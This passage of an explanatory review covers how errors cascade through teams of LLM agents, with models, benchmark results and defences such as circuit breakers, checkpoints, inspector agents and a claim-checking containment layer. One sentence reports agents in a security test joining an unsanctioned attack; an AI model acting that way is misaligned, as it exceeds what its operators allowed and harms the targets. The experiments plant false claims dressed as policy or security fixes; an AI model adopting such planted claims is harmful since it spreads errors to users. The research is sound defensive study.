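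The condition is not useful for a one-way pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next and gets nothing back. No error can return to the agent it came from, so ρ is zero and the condition never predicts growth. But an error at the start can still reach the end. If each stage adopts the error from the previous stage with probability 0.9, the error passes through six more stages 53% of the time.

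### A false notice in six frameworks

To test the model, Xie, Zhu and colleagues gave the first agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They used six software frameworks for building teams of agents. In five of them, every agent had adopted the error by the end, even in some teams with a reviewer. In chain layouts, the error spread one agent at a time. In hub layouts, it spread to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in open discussions it reached nearly every agent within three steps.

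The researchers then chose the values of β and δ that best matched the observed spread. The fitted adoption rates ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, and the correction rates from 0 to 0.025. With correction this rare, even two agents that read each other's messages are far above the threshold. The model matches the growth curves closely, but the researchers barely tested its most useful prediction, that an error will die out in a team below the threshold.

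The agents may have corrected so little because the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has little reason to doubt without contrary evidence. Errors spread much less when the researchers stated a false claim plainly in an ordinary message. The claim then reached the final product in 47% of tasks in one setting and in no more than 12% in all the others. When the message made the claim sound like company policy or an urgent security fix, the rate was 77% to 100% in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. How often agents adopt a claim thus depends heavily on how the message presents it, much as a few words about rank changed the outcome in the clinical pipeline.

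*From Spark to Fire* also argues that errors get harder to reverse with time. Teams had accumulated an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 when it came at step 6. These counts cover only what happened before the correction, so they are evidence that a late correction leaves more work to redo, but not that agents resist it more.

### Errors from the hub and errors from the workers

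Xie, Zhu and colleagues varied where an error started in two frameworks with a hub, CrewAI and LangGraph. The infection rate was 100% in both when they planted the error in the hub, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when they planted it in a worker.

The basic model misses part of this difference because it uses one adoption rate for every link. A hub that checks its workers' reports will adopt few of their errors, while workers who can't check the hub's commands will adopt most of its errors. If u is the adoption rate going up to the hub and d is the rate coming down, the growth factor becomes

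1 − δ + √(udw)

Suppose a hub has nine workers, u is 0.05 and d is 0.8. The square root of 9ud is 0.6, the same as for a team with a rate of 0.2 in both directions, so the two teams are equally prone to cascades by the threshold measure. But in the first team, an error that starts in the hub misleads an average of 7.2 workers in the next round, while an error that starts in one worker has only a 5% chance of misleading the hub.

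An experiment that makes a worker faulty therefore tends to favour hierarchy. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent at a time faulty in six systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or changed about a fifth of the lines in its messages. The tasks were coding, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging other models' answers.

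| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average fall in score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent, such as a judge, sees work from several others | 5.5 |
| Flat | Agents talk in both directions, with no leader | 10.5 |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

The researchers attribute the small fall in hierarchical teams' performance to an agent at the top that sees several answers to the same question. In one system, two debaters argue before a judge, so the judge sees a faulty debater's answer alongside a sound one. Both linear systems ended with an agent that tested the faulty coder's program, but their performance fell the most. A final check seems to work better when the checker has another answer for comparison.

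The faulty agent was never the one that produced the final result, so the experiment can't show what a faulty judge would do. The comparison may also make hierarchy look slightly better than it is, because two of the six systems, one linear and one flat, ran only the coding task, where faults did the most damage (a fall of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation). The experiment included only two systems for each structure, all running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which are much weaker than current models.

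The hub can also make mistakes that no one planted. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, keeping tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. In a central team, an orchestrator reviewed the subagents' work before combining it, while in an independent team, a program only joined the agents' answers together.

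On financial analysis, teams directed by a central orchestrator succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%. But on a planning task from the game Minecraft, central teams succeeded 28.2% of the time and single agents 56.8%. To make one item, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A central team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting job was necessary. The orchestrator's plan was the error, but it doesn't explain the whole loss, because independent teams, which had no orchestrator, did even worse, at 17.0%. Splitting a fixed budget among several agents probably hurt both kinds of team.

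### What the 17-fold figure measures

This work is best known for its error-amplification figures of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for central teams. The first version of the paper, based on 180 combinations of model, task and layout, presented these figures as the growth of unchecked errors. A 2026 revision, based on 260 combinations, keeps the figures but redefines them as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, estimated from records of the agents' token use. The revision also adds a separate ratio of error rates, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3.

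The figure 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents fail 53.4% of the time, so a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. The third column of the table shows the ratio calculated from the average success rates in the revision.

| Layout | Success rate | Failure rate relative to one agent | Extra work from coordination failures | Extra reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
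| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Open discussion | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Central team | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Central team with direct links between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

Some of these ratios fall below the paper's range, perhaps because it averages the benchmarks differently. Either way, central review removed most of the disadvantage of an independent team, but on average the reviewed team did no better than a single agent and took almost four times as many turns.

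The statistical evidence also became weaker. In the first version, amplification did significantly more harm on tasks with many tools. In the revision, neither this effect nor the effect of amplification by itself is significant. Amplification still appears to do more harm where single agents already perform well, but this result is not significant after correcting for the number of effects tested. Kim and colleagues use a single amplification value for each layout across all six benchmarks, so the analysis can't easily separate the effect of amplification from that of anything else that differs between the five layouts.

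In the same study, centralized teams with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents did better on a web-search task than those with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. Although the orchestrator's errors may spread furthest, it may make few of them when its job is easy.

### Longer pipelines

A pipeline has no hub, so if one stage misses an error, a later one has to catch it. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted an error near the start of a chain of calculations and counted how many later stages produced wrong results. The maximum in the table is the number of stages the error could still reach.

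| Stages in the pipeline | Later stages with wrong results, on average | Maximum | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1 | 93% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 2 | 93% |
| 5 | 2.80 | 3 | 93% |
| 6 | 3.63 | 4 | 91% |
| 7 | 4.67 | 5 | 93% |

In longer pipelines, the error spoiled more stages but about the same share of them. The researchers acknowledge that the design partly guarantees this result, because each stage calculates with the number it receives from the previous one. A single Claude model also played every stage, so the test doesn't show how separate agents would respond to each other.

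The type of fault made a much larger difference. When a tool failed, the model always recovered, because it detected the failure and did the sum itself. When an instruction was unclear, it recovered 30% of the time, by guessing what the instruction meant. It never recovered from a corrupted value, a conflict between earlier results or a step taken too soon. The pattern was similar when the same sums were presented as a loan application, although the model then recovered from 70% of tool failures.

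Retrying did not help with faults the model did not notice. The cause was still present, so the retry produced the same error and delayed its detection. A wrong answer that looks normal is therefore more dangerous in a pipeline than a visible failure. This matches what Zhou and colleagues found with lost and incomplete messages.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power grids need communication networks to control them, and communication networks need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, modelled two networks in which each node depends on a partner in the other. A cascade proceeds as follows:

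1. Some nodes in the first network fail.
2. Their partners in the second network fail too.
3. In each network, any node cut off from the largest connected cluster also fails.
4. These new failures take down their partners, and the process repeats until it stops.

If the links are random and each node has k of them on average, the share P of nodes still working at the end satisfies

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

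where p is the share that survives the initial damage. The expression in brackets is the chance that a node belongs to the largest cluster in its own network. It is squared because the node's partner must belong to one as well. For a network without partners, the square disappears. The table solves both equations for k = 4.

| Nodes lost at first | Still working, one network alone | Still working, two dependent networks |
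|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |

A network on its own degrades gradually and keeps a large working cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes. A pair of dependent networks collapses completely when the initial loss rises from 38% to 39%. An operator who watched the system cope with 38% would have little warning of the collapse. The model suggests that tighter dependence between networks makes them more fragile.

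In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) replaced these simple rules with a more realistic grid simulation, which mostly reversed the conclusion. In all but the most extreme version of their model, coupling the grid more closely to its communication network made the grid less vulnerable.

In the simple model, a link to the other network can only pass on a failure, while in the realistic model it also gives operators information and lets them adjust the grid before more equipment overloads. The 2003 Ohio blackout fits the realistic model, since the operators lacked the information that would have prompted them to disconnect some customers. Failures in a real grid also follow the flow of electricity instead of spreading from each node to its neighbours. In the Iberian cascade, for example, plants disconnected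 because of high voltage. A part of the grid that has separated from the rest can sometimes keep running, but the simple model treats it as failed.

Neither result shows whether interdependence is good or bad overall. The more realistic model covers one kind of system and assumes that the communication network helps with control. If a grid depends on that network but gets little useful control from it, the risk identified with the older model still applies.

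The epidemic model of LLM agents has the same limitation as the simple network model, because its links carry errors but not corrections. Suppose that in an open discussion of n agents, each colleague without the error corrects an agent that has it with probability γ per round. Early on, nearly all colleagues are free of the error, so the growth factor is roughly

1 − δ + (n−1)(β−γ)

Each extra agent makes the error die out faster if γ is greater than β, and grow faster if γ is smaller. An error in a sum probably falls in the first case because any agent can redo the sum, while a false notice probably falls in the second because no agent can verify it. This may be why open discussions spread the false notice so quickly in one study but failed slightly less often than single agents in another.

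Agents may also influence each other in ways their designers didn't plan. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an unsanctioned attack.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops sending work to a component that keeps failing, and tries it again later. If a broken tool takes 30 seconds to time out and an agent team calls it 200 times, the team waits 100 minutes without a breaker. A breaker that trips after five failures in a row cuts this to two and a half minutes, plus the time for a few later trials.

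A breaker that trips too easily cuts off healthy components. If a working tool fails 10% of its calls at random, a breaker that trips after two consecutive failures will almost certainly cut it off within 1,000 calls, while one that trips after five has about a 1% chance of doing so. In the 2025 AWS outage, automatic health checks likewise removed healthy equipment.

Circuit breakers add little overhead because they only count failures, but this also means they miss errors that look like successes. None of the three faults that *OrchestraBench* found unrecoverable would trip a breaker unless something else first flagged the output as wrong.

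### Checkpoints

A checkpoint saves a state the system can return to. It is useful only if the state was saved before the error occurred or has been verified. For example, a checkpoint taken after stage 3 will preserve a mistake from stage 2.

Checking work more often wastes more effort on good work but reduces how much has to be redone after a mistake. Suppose a pipeline has seven stages, each of which takes 1 unit of effort and goes wrong 5% of the time. A perfect check takes 0.5 units, and when a check fails, the pipeline repeats every stage since the previous check.

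| When the pipeline checks its work | Average cost of a correct result |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | 10.7 |
| After stages 3 and 7 | 9.6 |
| After every stage | 11.1 |

When each stage has a 20% error rate, checking after every stage becomes the cheapest option, at 13.1, compared with 35.8 for checking only at the end. The calculation assumes that a repeated stage gets a fresh chance to succeed. Repeated stages in the pipeline experiments did not, because the cause of the error was still there. The same would probably be true of most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced.

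Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that a verified checkpoint helps a model recover from faults. When they told the model the correct value from the previous stage and allowed it to make corrections, it recovered from 67% of the faults it usually missed. When they allowed corrections but didn't provide the value, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary pipeline. These figures come from only 24 pairs of runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

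### Self-healing orchestrators

A self-healing orchestrator diagnoses a failure, chooses a repair and continues the task. So far, recovery has depended mostly on whether the failure is easy to detect. PANDA recovered well from crashes, while Magentic-One often detected a loop without correcting the false assumption that caused it. The researchers supplied the answer from the previous stage in the test that produced the 67% recovery rate, so that result doesn't show that an orchestrator can heal a pipeline by itself.

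An agent that reviews messages can provide some of the missing diagnosis. Huang, Zhou and colleagues added an Inspector, which reviews and corrects messages, and instructed the other agents to challenge what they received. In the two more vulnerable systems they tried, this combination recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent. The Inspector was always sound in these tests. A faulty one could spread errors as widely as a faulty hub, because every message passes through it.

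### Checking claims between agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues built a containment layer that combines several of these ideas. It intercepts each message, splits it into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree and sends back those that conflict, with the evidence and a request to rewrite them. It has three settings for claims it can neither confirm nor reject. "Speed" forwards them with a warning, "Balanced" verifies only those from hubs, and "Strict" verifies them all. After a fixed number of rewrites, a circuit breaker drops any claim that still conflicts, so the agents can't get stuck in a loop.

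The researchers planted a false claim in every task and counted a result as safe only if it was usable and free of the error. They compared the layer with three other defences: agents reviewing their own messages, AGrail checking whole messages, and a check on which agent could pass work to which. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the tokens needed for each safe result. It assumes that failed runs use as many tokens as successful ones and that someone recognises and repeats the failed ones.

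| Defence | Safe results | Tokens per successful run | Time per successful run | Tokens per safe result, counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 seconds | 40,000 |
| AGrail | 11% | 19,900 | 99 seconds | 181,000 |
| Check on who passes work to whom | 16% | 13,300 | 65 seconds | 83,000 |
| Containment layer, Speed | 88% | 21,200 | 150 seconds | 24,000 |
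| Containment layer, Balanced | 91% | 30,800 | 180 seconds | 34,000 |
| Containment layer, Strict | 93% | 57,600 | 218 seconds | 62,000 |

AGrail kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but most of those results were unusable. It would have scored fairly well on a measure that counted only stopped errors. Self-review uses the fewest tokens per successful run, but it fails so often that the Speed setting uses fewer once failed runs are counted. Going from Speed to Strict gains only 5 percentage points and nearly triples token use.

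Blocking was essential. When the researchers kept the checks but stopped the layer from blocking claims or sending them back, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. This version still used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended team. As with the unused warnings in long agent runs, detecting the error barely helped because the system did not act on it.

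The layer checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built for it, so it might do much worse on questions that no such reference covers. Ordinary work also contains fewer planted falsehoods. An undefended run used about 7,400 tokens, so if failed runs are easy to recognise and repeat, the Speed setting saves tokens only when such a falsehood appears in at least roughly 70% of tasks. Below that rate, the reason to use the layer is to prevent errors that nobody would otherwise notice.
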